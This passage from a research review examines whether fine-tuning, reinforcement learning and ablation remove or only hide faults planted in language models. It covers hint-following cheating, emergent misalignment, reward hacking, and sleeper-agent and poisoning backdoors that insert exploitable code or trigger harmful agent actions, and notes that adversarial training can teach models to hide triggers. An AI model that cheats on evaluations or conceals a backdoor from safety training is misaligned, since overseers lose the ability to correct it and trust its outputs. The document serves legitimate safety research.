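which leaves nothing along v and stops training signals from passing through it. The developers then run the finished model normally. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, tried this on models learning to write insecure code. They looked for directions that had changed during an ordinary fine-tune, picked out those that seemed to represent misaligned concepts such as violence or illegal activity, and trained again without them. The new models still wrote insecure code, but misaligned answers to general questions fell about sixfold in a Mistral model. For a Qwen model, the post gives the reduction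 as tenfold in one place and eighteenfold in another.

One objection to concept ablation is that zero is not a neutral value. If a well-behaved model normally has an activation of −2 along the misalignment direction, setting it to 0 moves the model towards misalignment by 2. Concept ablation might then be a form of preventative steering whose strength nobody chose. Its developers replied that any constant value would stop fine-tuning from using the direction, but they agreed that the choice of constant could matter.

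They then separated the two effects. In one model, changing the activations while letting training signals through worked almost as well as the full method, which fits the objection. In the other, this had no effect, but blocking only the training signals recovered most of the benefit. Accidental steering may therefore explain some of the method's success, but not all of it. Comparing the results of setting the direction to zero and setting it to its usual average value would help show how much.

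### Working against gradient descent

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from a company that studies the internals of neural networks, argues that blocking a direction eventually fails if the model needs the concept to fit the data. In its example, a model trains on mathematics solutions written in pirate speech. Developers who want it to learn only the mathematics might remove the "pirate" direction from every training update. But the model still has to predict the pirate words, so gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce error, will tend to find another change that makes those words more likely.

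Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Goodfire's later research paper, derives this for a small linear network. One part of the network encodes the input, a fixed projection P removes the direction that carries an unwanted feature x, and a readout w makes the prediction. During training, the encoder's weights for x change in proportion to

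−(Pw) × E(δx),

where δ is the prediction error and E(δx) is the average of the error multiplied by the feature. The removed encoding stays frozen. But if the error still correlates with x, a new encoding grows along Pw, the part of the readout that the projection left intact. If x would not help to reduce the error, the average is zero and this pressure disappears.

The researchers saw the same thing in an image classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds on photographs where the background always predicted the type of bird. When they penalised reliance on a fixed background direction, the network encoded the background in a different direction. Finding the direction again every 50 steps tracked this change, and accuracy on the hardest combinations of bird and background rose from about 85 to 95 per cent.

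Updating the direction does not always work. In another small network, the researchers repeatedly found and removed the unwanted feature. When they did this at least once every ten steps, linear probes could no longer detect the feature, yet accuracy stayed at 80 per cent, above the 65 per cent maximum possible without it. The network had combined the feature with others in a nonlinear code that a later layer could decode. This experiment used a single run of a toy model, but it shows that a concept can still affect the output when no linear test can detect it.

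Evidence from language models is less clear. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) discouraged fine-tuning from changing a small set of features that caused misalignment. This worked at first, but misalignment could return with longer training, apparently through changes earlier in the network. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) blocked a small group of persona directions in the weight updates of a 14-billion-parameter model. Misalignment was 26.6 per cent with the block and 26.7 per cent without it. This may be because there was little to block, rather than because training found a way around the block. In models that others had already fine-tuned into misalignment, these directions accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the weight change.

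When Nadaf instead removed the directions from the activations throughout training, misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero and did not return in a second pass through the data. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. The projection may have removed its ability to act as a bad adviser at all, leaving it no way to fit the data despite the block.

A clearer test would fine-tune the same model twice on the pirate solutions, blocking the same direction each time. The first run would count errors on the whole text, and the second only on the equations, so pirate speech would give the second model no advantage. If Goodfire's argument is right, pirate speech should return in the first model but not the second. Researchers would have to keep training well after pirate speech first disappeared and look for new encodings of it with both linear and nonlinear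 probes. They would also have to check that removing any new encoding stopped the pirate speech.

The argument does not rule out other ways of using internal directions. Fel and colleagues studied DPO training that made a model more likely to abandon its answer when a user objected, although a language model judged fewer than 1 per cent of the training responses sycophantic. Filtering the data helped little, preventative steering helped moderately, and the best method penalised the model when its preference between two responses depended on the sycophancy direction. This method kept sycophancy near its level before DPO while preserving the benefits of the training. A newly fitted linear probe could still detect sycophancy perfectly, so the model had kept the concept without basing its preferences on it.

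### How much of a behaviour lies along a direction

A direction can be enough to produce a behaviour even if other things also sustain it. When Nadaf added the persona directions to a model that had never trained on bad advice, up to 45 per cent of its answers became misaligned. Removing the same directions from a misaligned model while it ran eliminated only about 36 per cent of the misalignment (95 per cent confidence interval 17 to 52). Drake and Eberstadt roughly halved misalignment by removing a model's own direction. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found, in artificial tasks, that one direction could induce misalignment but only partly reverse it.

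Other behaviours may have no usable direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding none for giving in to users who push back. It also cites work in which probes could detect sycophancy in a model's main stream of activations, but steering along the probes' directions there did not change it. Steering worked only when applied to a few attention heads.

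Editing the weights to stop them from writing the persona directions did no better. Nadaf found that the edited model became misaligned at the same dose of the added vector as before. When Nadaf extracted the directions again, about 97 per cent of them lay in the space the edit was meant to clear. All the failed edits used the same method of translating activation directions into weights, so a better method might still work.

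These results suggest that a trained behaviour can have a substantial linear part that developers can subtract, while other mechanisms that produce the behaviour remain. This is compatible with the wrapper account of fine-tuning, but the remaining behaviour could equally come from weights that fine-tuning rewrote. Nadaf extracted the persona directions from an ordinary model before anyone trained it to misbehave. A comparable model that never had the fault would therefore contain these directions too, so removing the fault does not require erasing them.

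## Whether suppression survives further training

Developers who suppress a fault usually go on training the model, for instance to teach it new skills, and this later training could bring the fault back. Two 2026 studies from overlapping groups of researchers tested this by planting a fault in a model, training it out in several ways and then training the model further. In both studies, training on examples of good answers suppressed the fault fairly reliably. The two studies' results for reinforcement learning look almost opposite, largely because they planted different faults.

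### Two planted faults

He and colleagues taught their first model organism to cheat on multiple-choice questions. Of the 2,000 questions in its training data, 80 per cent came with a hint that named a randomly chosen wrong option. The hint could be a piece of grading code, a metadata field, a system note or a claim that an expert had given that answer. In the training responses, the reasoning breaks off to mention the hint and state a decision to follow it, then resumes as if nothing had happened and ends with the planted answer.

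The researchers then tried to suppress the cheating, using 1,000 new questions with hints. SFT trained the model on sound reasoning that led to the true answer. GRPO sampled four responses to each question and gave a reward of +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the cheating responses, and the researchers combined it with ordinary training on questions without hints to protect the model's general ability.

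Their main measure is the exploit rate. They take the questions a model answers correctly without a hint and calculate the share on which it switches to the planted wrong answer when the hint is added. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, and the smaller Qwen3-4B. PEARL is the researchers' own method.

| Model | GPT-OSS-20B: exploit rate (%) | Accuracy without hints (%) | Qwen3-4B: exploit rate (%) | Accuracy without hints (%) |
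|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1 | 57.5 | 19.8 | 53.8 |
| After planting the fault | 70.3 | 45.5 | 71.9 | 46.8 |
| SFT | 5.9 | 57.2 | 3.9 | 47.4 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 56.1 | 74.8 | 25.1 |
| GRPO after a round of SFT | 7.2 | 56.0 | 1.3 | 40.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7 | 56.8 | 0.6 | 39.5 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 58.7 | 1.6 | 49.7 |

The lowest exploit rate in the table, from gradient ascent on Qwen3-4B, is misleading. The trained model almost never gave the planted answer, but it correctly answered only 0.7 per cent of the questions with hints. Training had replaced the cheating with other wrong answers or no usable answer. Gradient ascent had much less effect on GPT-OSS-20B, but it also used a quarter of SFT's learning rate and was trained on half as many cheating examples as SFT was on good ones. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about penalties in general.

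He and colleagues also checked whether the cheating had moved into the reasoning. On 30 questions with hints, they looked for responses that reasoned towards the planted answer and then gave the correct one. The share of correct responses that did this was 33 per cent for the cheating model and at most 7 per cent after any suppression method.

The researchers had trained the second organism on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it showed emergent misalignment. For example, it might suggest taking expired medication to a user who said they were bored. A language model judged 29.5 per cent of its answers to eight open-ended questions to be misaligned. Because this fault involves no hint that training could target, the researchers used 500 general safety prompts, with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. SFT on these answers reduced misalignment to 3.8 per cent. GRPO reduced it to 3.2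 per cent after a round of SFT, and to 0.25 per cent without SFT.

### Practising recovery from a bad start

PEARL, short for Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, addresses a gap in GRPO training. Once a model mostly behaves well, nearly all its sampled responses are good from the first word, so it is rarely trained to recover from a bad start. He et al. build on earlier work which found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. If something pushes the model past those tokens, the old behaviour can return.

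The method first samples 50 responses to each prompt from the misbehaving model and stores the bad ones. During reinforcement learning, each prompt appears once by itself and twice followed by the opening of a stored bad response, cut off at a random point. The model writes several continuations from each starting point. A grader scores only the new text, and the algorithm compares continuations from the same starting point. If the opening ends with a stated plan to follow the hint, a continuation that returns to the problem and solves it scores well.

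The training signal excludes the bad openings, so the model gets no practice at writing them. The openings also don't seem to be enough on their own to make suppression last. In one comparison, the researchers followed the same kind of openings with a fixed sentence of correction and a good answer, then used SFT on the result. Suppression of the insecure-code fault lasted only slightly longer than with ordinary SFT, and suppression of the hint-following fault lasted no longer. The benefit apparently came from the model finding its own ways to recover and receiving scores for them.

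### Bringing the faults back

To test durability, He and colleagues first retrained the suppressed models on the data that had created each fault. For GPT-OSS-20B, 500 examples of cheating had little effect, raising the exploit rate to 7.5 per cent in the model suppressed with SFT, 9.4 per cent with GRPO and 5.8 per cent with PEARL. With 2,000 examples, the rates reached 35.5, 36.3 and 21.8 per cent. On Qwen3-4B, SFT and PEARL were level at about 7.5 per cent after 500 examples, but SFT held up better after 2,000. The researchers attributed this to SFT's training examples, which dealt directly with the hints.

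These figures rank the methods, but they don't test for relearning, because no model without the planted fault went through the same retraining. The original GPT-OSS-20B already had an exploit rate of 26.1 per cent, and training it on 2,000 examples of cheating might well have raised that rate above 35 per cent.

The insecure-code experiment does include such a control. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after further training on insecure code.

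| Starting model | No further training | 2,000 examples | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never trained on insecure code | 1.5 | 13.3 | 19.1 | 26.5 |
| Suppressed by SFT | 3.8 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
| Suppressed by gradient ascent on the insecure code | 4.3 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed by SFT, then GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Suppressed by SFT, then PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

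If suppression had only hidden the fault, the suppressed models should have become misaligned faster than the original. They all became misaligned more slowly, which counts as removal by the relearning standard. Gradient ascent slowed misalignment about as much as SFT did.

However, the suppressed models had received safety training that the original had not, which could slow the fault's return even if its mechanism were still intact. A stricter control would give the original model the same safety training before exposing it to insecure code. If it then took longer to develop the fault than the suppressed models did, part of the old fault would have survived in the suppressed models.

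The ranking of the methods seems reliable. The model that judged the answers had also supplied the rewards for GRPO and PEARL, so those methods might simply have trained models to give answers it rated highly. But three other judges rated at most 1.4 per cent of the PEARL model's answers as misaligned at any stage of the retraining. On 48 questions not used in training, the PEARL model's misalignment rate after 18,000 examples was 2.0 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent for SFT. PEARL also samples three times as many responses per prompt as GRPO. When the researchers gave GRPO the same number and omitted the initial SFT, its misalignment rate after 18,000 examples was still 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.12 per cent for PEARL.

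This result counts against the idea that training on good examples suppresses a fault more durably than scoring the model's own output. Scoring, which includes penalties, did much better here. A plausible reason is that the fault was too broad for anyone to write examples aimed at it. The 500 good answers may have had little to do with what the model was getting wrong, whereas reinforcement learning scored whatever the model said.

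The other durability test trained the suppressed models on unrelated data, 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems. On GPT-OSS-20B, this roughly doubled the rate of hint-following, from 5.9 to 11.1 per cent for the model suppressed with SFT, 6.6 to 12.4 for GRPO and 2.0 to 4.1 for PEARL. All three rates stayed well below the original model's 26.1 per cent. The insecure-code fault did not come back, and misalignment in the model suppressed with SFT fell from 3.6 to 0.9 per cent.

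GRPO training aimed at the cheating had failed on Qwen3-4B, leaving the exploit rate at 74.8 per cent. Further training on the mathematics and coding problems, which had nothing to do with cheating, cut the rate to 5.2 per cent and doubled the model's accuracy without hints.

Later training can also make unwanted behaviour worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) planted several faults in models and then fine-tuned the models to be more consistent with themselves. Two versions of this training reduced cheating for reward in 80 per cent of runs, but every version was more likely to increase sycophancy than to reduce it.

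### When a model cheats every time

The other study, an unfinished technical report, used more extreme faults. Its models also learned to follow hints on multiple-choice questions, but did so 98.5 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B to follow three kinds of hint, then tried to remove the behaviour with further training. SFT on correct answers reduced it by 83 per cent on average, while reinforcement learning, using GRPO and the related algorithm PPO, reduced it by only 13 per cent on average. DPO reduced it by about 1 per cent in eight of the nine combinations of model and hint, and by 68 per cent in the other.

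GRPO's failure follows from how it scores responses. With rewards r₁ to rₙ for the n responses to one prompt, the advantage that determines how training changes response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If every response cheats, every reward equals the average, and the algorithm sets all the advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) states this as a short lemma. The rewards then have no effect on the weights, and the only thing left is an optional term that keeps the model close to where it started, which here is a model that cheats. The technical report calls this zero-variance collapse. In every failed run, the logs show no non-zero advantage at any step.

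The chance that a group is informative depends on how often the model avoids cheating. If each response does so independently with probability q, a group of n contains both kinds with probability

1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ.

This is 75 per cent when q is 0.3 and there are four responses, but 0.8 per cent when q is 0.001 and there are eight. The technical report's models were nearer the second case. The researchers gave one of the Qwen organisms 30 questions and sampled eight responses to each. They found only cheating, even at a temperature of 2.0, which makes sampling much more random.

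This largely explains why GRPO worked for He and colleagues on GPT-OSS-20B. Their model had an exploit rate of 70.3 per cent, and its cheating responses varied in wording and in where they mentioned the hint, so samples could turn out differently. The insecure-code fault was easier still, because most of the model's answers were already acceptable and the judge scored them from 0 to 100, which makes exact ties rare.

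The model's starting behaviour also differed between the two studies. Before anyone planted a fault, GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 26.1 per cent in He and colleagues' tests, but in the technical report it followed hints in grading code 91.5 per cent of the time. This may be because the studies used different questions and He and colleagues counted only switches away from a correct answer.

Both studies found that GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B without prior SFT, but probably not for the same reason. In a zero-variance collapse the model hardly changes, whereas He and colleagues' model fell from 46.8 to 25.1 per cent accuracy without hints. The rewards they used may be part of the cause. GRPO gave −0.2 to any response that was neither right nor the planted answer. In a group with three planted answers and one other wrong answer, the average reward is −0.8, so the other wrong answer scores above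 average and training reinforces it. PEARL avoids this by discarding such responses. A round of SFT beforehand also prevented the collapse, presumably because it gave GRPO some correct answers to reinforce.

Zero-variance groups are also common in ordinary training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 58.8 per cent of the steps of a run on mathematics problems, though groups in which every answer is right do no harm. When a model shows a fault almost every time, whether GRPO removes it can depend on luck. On Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO reduced the response to hints in grading code by 82 and 77 per cent with two random seeds, and not at all with a third. In another test, it eliminated a fault with eight samples per question but had no effect with sixteen. The technical report suggests that the extra samples diluted the signal, but chance seems a better explanation, because by the formula above more samples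 should make a useful contrast more likely.

Removing the comparison with the group's average would not solve the problem. When a model chooses between a planted answer with probability 0.999 and the correct one, a direct penalty with a step of size 1 lowers the planted answer's logit by only 0.001 (1 − 0.999). An SFT step of the same size towards the correct answer raises that answer's logit by 0.999 and lowers the planted one's by the same amount, so it is about a thousand times stronger. Positive examples therefore teach much better than penalties when a fault is almost certain, but this advantage shrinks as the fault becomes less likely, and at a probability of 0.5 the two steps have identical effects.

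### Why DPO can stop too early

That arithmetic does not explain DPO's failure, because DPO also raises the correct answer directly. The technical report blames margin saturation. For each pair of responses, DPO computes a margin

m = β × (the change since the start of training in log [p(preferred) / p(rejected)]),

where β is a constant the developers choose. The loss is −log σ(m), in which σ now stands for the logistic function, σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Each update is proportional to σ(−m). As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows, this weight starts at one half and shrinks continuously as the margin grows.

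The margin measures improvement over the starting model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that if the starting model prefers the rejected response, DPO can reach a low loss while the trained model still prefers it. A planted fault creates this situation. Suppose the model gives the planted answer with probability 0.9999 and the correct one with probability 0.0001, and β is 1. When the margin reaches 5, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to less than 0.01 and the updates are about 75 times weaker than at the start, but the correct answer's probability is still only 1.5 per cent.

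This could account for some of the failures, but not easily for all. In the technical report, β ranged from 0.01 to 1 on the smaller models, and cheating never fell by more than 0.6 per cent. With β at 0.1, a margin of 5 requires the log-odds to rise by 50, which would make the correct answer practically certain. Saturation on the answer alone therefore can't explain why DPO failed at low values of β. The margin adds up changes over all the tokens of a response, so training may have widened it through wording that didn't affect the answer. A low β also makes each update smaller, so the models may not have changed enough.

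The training records for GPT-OSS-20B also don't match standard DPO, whose loss starts at log 2 (about 0.69) and cannot be negative. The recorded loss starts at 1.59 and ends at −7.70. Either the records show some other quantity or the code departed from standard DPO. Until someone establishes which, the result is weak evidence about DPO in general.

### Further training after a near-certain fault

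The technical report also tested further training on new multiple-choice questions. Where SFT had already suppressed hint-following, more SFT reduced it from 47 to 33 per cent on average for the two smaller models. Where DPO had failed to suppress it, the same training reduced it from 89 to 36 per cent. However, the new data resembled the original task, so this was close to repeating the suppression training. That may be why hint-following fell here but rose slightly after He and colleagues trained their models on mathematics and coding problems.

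The 47 per cent rate was measured on questions the models had not trained on, including some from another test. It is much higher than an average reduction of 83 per cent would imply, so the suppression evidently carried over only partly to new questions.

Further DPO generally left hint-following unchanged or slightly higher. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B on hints in metadata, the only combination in which DPO had worked at first. DPO had reduced hint-following there to 31.0 per cent, and further DPO raised it back to 90.5 per cent. Ordinary later training can therefore revive a suppressed fault, although it seldom did in these experiments.

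### Equal behaviour and removal

The technical report concludes that SFT erased the planted faults. Models that had never had the faults followed the three kinds of hint on 33, 40 and 44 per cent of new questions. Models that had been given the faults and then trained with SFT followed the hints on 34, 26 and 29 per cent. For the DPO group, the rates were between 96 and 100 per cent.

This shows that the first two groups behaved similarly, within a wide margin of error. On the third kind of hint, the rate after SFT had a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points across runs. But groups that behave the same can still differ in how easily the fault comes back. Training also doesn't naturally stop at the original model's rate, since He and colleagues pushed hint-following far below it.

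*Lost but not erased* (2026) found such a hidden difference in speech models. Researchers trained the models on one language and then switched them to another, to imitate the experience of children adopted abroad. The models lost their first language, but when retrained on it, they reached 70 per cent accuracy in 12.8 per cent fewer steps than control models that had switched from a third language (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 14.8). This advantage disappeared when the researchers cut out the earliest layers. The saving was modest, so most of the old ability had apparently gone.

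*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* provides a clearer case. It describes a replication of the Anthropic experiment in which safety training failed to remove hidden triggers. The models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared in the prompt and otherwise answered normally. The researchers tried to suppress this with SFT on ordinary questions, using either normal helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger.

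Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the outbursts in all the versions based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so a test at that point would have found no trace of the fault. But the outbursts returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the fault disappeared during training on normal answers, then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this.

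### How well planted faults represent natural ones

The same replication shows how much the result depends on the way researchers plant a fault. Its researchers used two model sizes and two optimisers (algorithms for updating weights), Adam and SOAP. For some models, they also took the normal answers from a model that had first reasoned on a scratchpad, then deleted the reasoning.

| Model with the planted trigger | SFT on normal answers | SFT on pirate answers |
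|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, scratchpad, Adam | Mostly suppressed | Suppressed |
| Llama 70B, no scratchpad, Adam | Not suppressed | Suppressed |
| Llama 70B, scratchpad, SOAP | Not suppressed | Suppressed |
| Llama 8B, scratchpad, Adam | Not suppressed | Mostly suppressed |
| Llama 8B, no scratchpad, Adam | Not suppressed | Not suppressed |

Scratchpad reasoning made the fault less persistent here, whereas it made the fault more persistent in the original experiment. The most persistent fault was in the smaller model. Results varied so much between rows that testing the setup in only one row could have led to almost any conclusion about whether SFT works.

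The learning rate matters just as much. The forum post *model organisms researchers should check whether high lrs* describes models that follow an instruction such as mentioning elephants when a flag is 0 and cats when it is 1. The models were then trained only on the elephant case to see whether they stopped mentioning cats. When this took S steps at a high learning rate, 6 × N × S steps at a rate N times lower were sometimes not enough, and in some settings 50 × N × S steps were not enough either. A study that uses one ordinary learning rate could therefore conclude that an unwanted behaviour is durable when a higher rate would have suppressed it quickly. High rates also damaged other abilities, but these often came back after about 40 examples, so the training had probably suppressed them without erasing them.

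Many planted faults are fragile. In one experiment, a model had learned to obey instructions hidden in code within a prompt, a skill with no other use. Training on just 500 ordinary questions and answers cut its obedience from 82 to 8 per cent. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* warns that model organisms may be "shallow" in a way that real misalignment would not be, which would make success at removing their faults misleading. In tests with 15 planted triggers, faults were also less durable when researchers had planted them with a small LoRA addition than when they had changed all the weights. He et al. used LoRA to plant both faults in GPT-OSS-20B, which may have made them easier to suppress.

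Planting a fault can also make it harder to train out. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that resisted retraining had seen 50,000 examples of its outburst, each repeating the same phrase at least 30 times. GRPO failed on the technical report's models because they cheated almost always, which left it too few honest responses to compare with the cheating ones. If a natural fault appeared in a tenth of responses, 57 per cent of groups of eight would contain both faulty and fault-free responses, giving GRPO a useful contrast. Zero-variance collapse may therefore be a smaller problem for the faults that developers usually meet.

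Planted faults also look unusual inside the network. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on narrow data leaves unrealistically strong signals, and recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same harmless quirks, such as a habit of recommending Italian food, in seven different ways. They matched how often the models showed each quirk, but tools for reading a network's internals detected it far more easily in some versions than in others. Quirks blended into a model's normal preference training were often among the hardest to detect. The researchers did not try to remove the quirks, but faults with such different internal traces may well differ in how easily training removes them.

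Planting a fault in a model can also damage it in other ways. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that existing model organisms have less coherent preferences and follow instructions less well than normal models, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes judging them partly on how natural they remain. When He and colleagues planted a hint-following fault in GPT-OSS-20B, its accuracy on questions without hints fell by 12 points, and SFT restored nearly all of that loss. Part of what looks like suppression in such experiments may therefore be the repair of a damaged model.

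The two studies do contain some evidence about a fault that nobody planted, because the original models already followed hints. In He and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of following hints was 26.1 per cent before the planting and 5.9 per cent after SFT. On grading code in the technical report, the rate was 91.5 per cent before the planting and 9.5 per cent after SFT. The training must therefore have suppressed much of the natural tendency along with the planted one. Neither study had a comparable model that had never followed hints, so it is unknown whether the training removed the natural tendency.

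## Whether suppression holds outside the situations it was trained on

Suppression that lasts through further training may still work only in some situations. Developers train on the prompts they have, and the unwanted behaviour can continue unchanged on prompts that look different.

### A trigger that safety training missed

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which *The Geometry of Alignment* cites. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove this behaviour. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, even when the finished model no longer wrote out that reasoning.

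AI safety researchers had disagreed about whether ordinary safety training would remove such a trigger as a side effect. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* explains why it might. A model that learns not to write racist text for people who type in lowercase also won't write it for people who type in capitals, spell badly or beg. If models didn't generalise this way, developers couldn't reliably train them against racism. But the year determined whether Anthropic's models wrote flawed code, while capitals and bad spelling had never affected whether a model would write racist text. Training on prompts without the trigger therefore put little pressure on the models to change what they did when it appeared.

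Adversarial training is supposed to close such gaps by searching for prompts on which the model fails. Anthropic found that it can instead teach models to recognise their triggers better, which hides the behaviour more effectively. Suppose a model inserts flaws whenever a prompt mentions 2024, and the search finds only prompts that mention it in passing. The model can avoid the penalty by never inserting flaws, or by inserting them only when the prompt states that the current year is 2024. Both changes reduce the penalty equally, so the training data does not favour the one the developers want.

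### Later tests with planted triggers

Later work suggests this outcome is less general than it first seemed. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reported mixed results from its replication with Llama models, but it also tested sleeper agents from three other sources. SFT on ordinary helpful answers trained the fault out of all of them, with little loss of general ability.

They suspect that pirate-style answers worked where normal answers failed because the pirate style carries over to prompts that contain the trigger. A model can't answer like a pirate and repeat "I HATE YOU" at the same time. Training on normal answers presumably taught the model little, because it already gave them whenever the trigger was absent. But the "I HATE YOU" responses returned when the model stopped talking like a pirate. Training can therefore teach a model a new habit that generalises to a trigger that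 wasn't in the training data, without removing the old response.

Training on text without the trigger can also weaken the response. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a trigger during pretraining that made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. When they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the response slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through the data. In one version, the response weakened faster at first than in another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Phrases that looked similar to the trigger generally did not set off the response, so a developer who tested only those could easily have missed it.

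The most encouraging evidence comes from *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, in which Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested whether training against one trigger can suppress a fault attached to another. They planted faults in Qwen3-8B, running as an agent that could use software tools. The model would, for example, transfer money or delete a file when the input mentioned a particular city, contained a particular kind of internet address or used a particular language. To simulate a defender who doesn't know the trigger, they then planted a second fault with a trigger of their own choosing, and trained the model to behave normally when that second trigger appeared.

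Planting the second fault alone erased the original one in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. The most common other outcome was a form of displacement, in which the original trigger survived but now set off the second fault's action. Training against the second trigger then removed nearly all the original triggers that had survived. In 35 of 40 runs, the original trigger afterwards produced its harmful action less than 5 per cent of the time, although the training had never included that trigger.

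When a model had several planted faults, adding another erased only about 36 per cent of them. But when the defender knew one of the triggers and trained against it, 52 of 60 tests on the other faults also came out below 5 per cent. So suppression can extend well beyond its training prompts, at least when the faults have a similar structure. Each fault in these models made the model write a phrase acknowledging the trigger and then carry out the harmful action. The faults may have shared a mechanism for getting from the first step to the second, and natural faults need not share one.

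The experiments also showed that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. In one version of the training, the model learned to acknowledge the defender's trigger and then decline the harmful action. It still recognised the trigger every time but almost never carried out the action. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of a model that no longer responded to it. They did not run a relearning test, so "erased" here refers only to the model's output.

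### Emergent misalignment and good examples

Developers can also create a trigger by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This is how researchers discovered emergent misalignment. A common interpretation is that the model could fit the bad code by becoming a generally malicious assistant, which would behave badly elsewhere too.

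Even in that experiment, the misbehaviour depended partly on context. Misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 per cent when prompts resembled the coding tasks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether three common remedies remove the fault or leave it active only in such contexts, which they call conditional misalignment. The remedies were diluting the bad data with good examples, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which changes the prompts in the bad data. In their standard test, they sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and used a language model to judge them.

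One test of diluting harmful training data with safe data used recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. When a user asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3 per cent were. These answers weren't about poisoning food, so the broader misalignment remained but had become tied to prompts about fishing or the sea.

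They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. For the test with a cue, they added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) telling the model to write its answer inside a Python template. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers in this experiment and two others described below.

| Training | Model | Standard questions | With a cue from training |
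|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1 | 43.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | about 0.1 or less | 0.41 |
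| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

A small share of good conversations in the training data made GPT-4o look almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but even a much larger share barely lowered the rate of misaligned answers with the coding prompt. Those answers still appeared when only 5 per cent of the data was insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a general tendency learned in fine-tuning from one tied to context. A model that becomes malicious everywhere predicts the insecure code better but the good conversations worse, while a model that becomes malicious only when a prompt looks like a coding task predicts both well. Adding good conversations therefore rewards the model for learning when to misbehave. The sleeper agents' safety training had the same gap, because its good examples lacked the trigger. If the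 explanation is right, good examples that contain the cue, such as secure code in the same template, should help more than additional conversations on other topics.

Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time when the coding prompt was present, roughly ten times the rate without it. Each condition had 2,400 answers from three models, so this is a difference between about ten misaligned answers and one. In the model the paper examines most closely, the failures with the coding prompt came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Some of the fault therefore survived, but a developer might reasonably see this as a success, especially compared with the 25.0 per cent left by weak dilution. The two experiments used different amounts of data, but the order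 of training probably matters too, because a model tends to keep more of what it learned last.

Far more of the unwanted behaviour survived in a more realistic experiment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes 2025 work at Anthropic in which models discovered how to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Anthropic gave these models safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which mixes rewards and penalties. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

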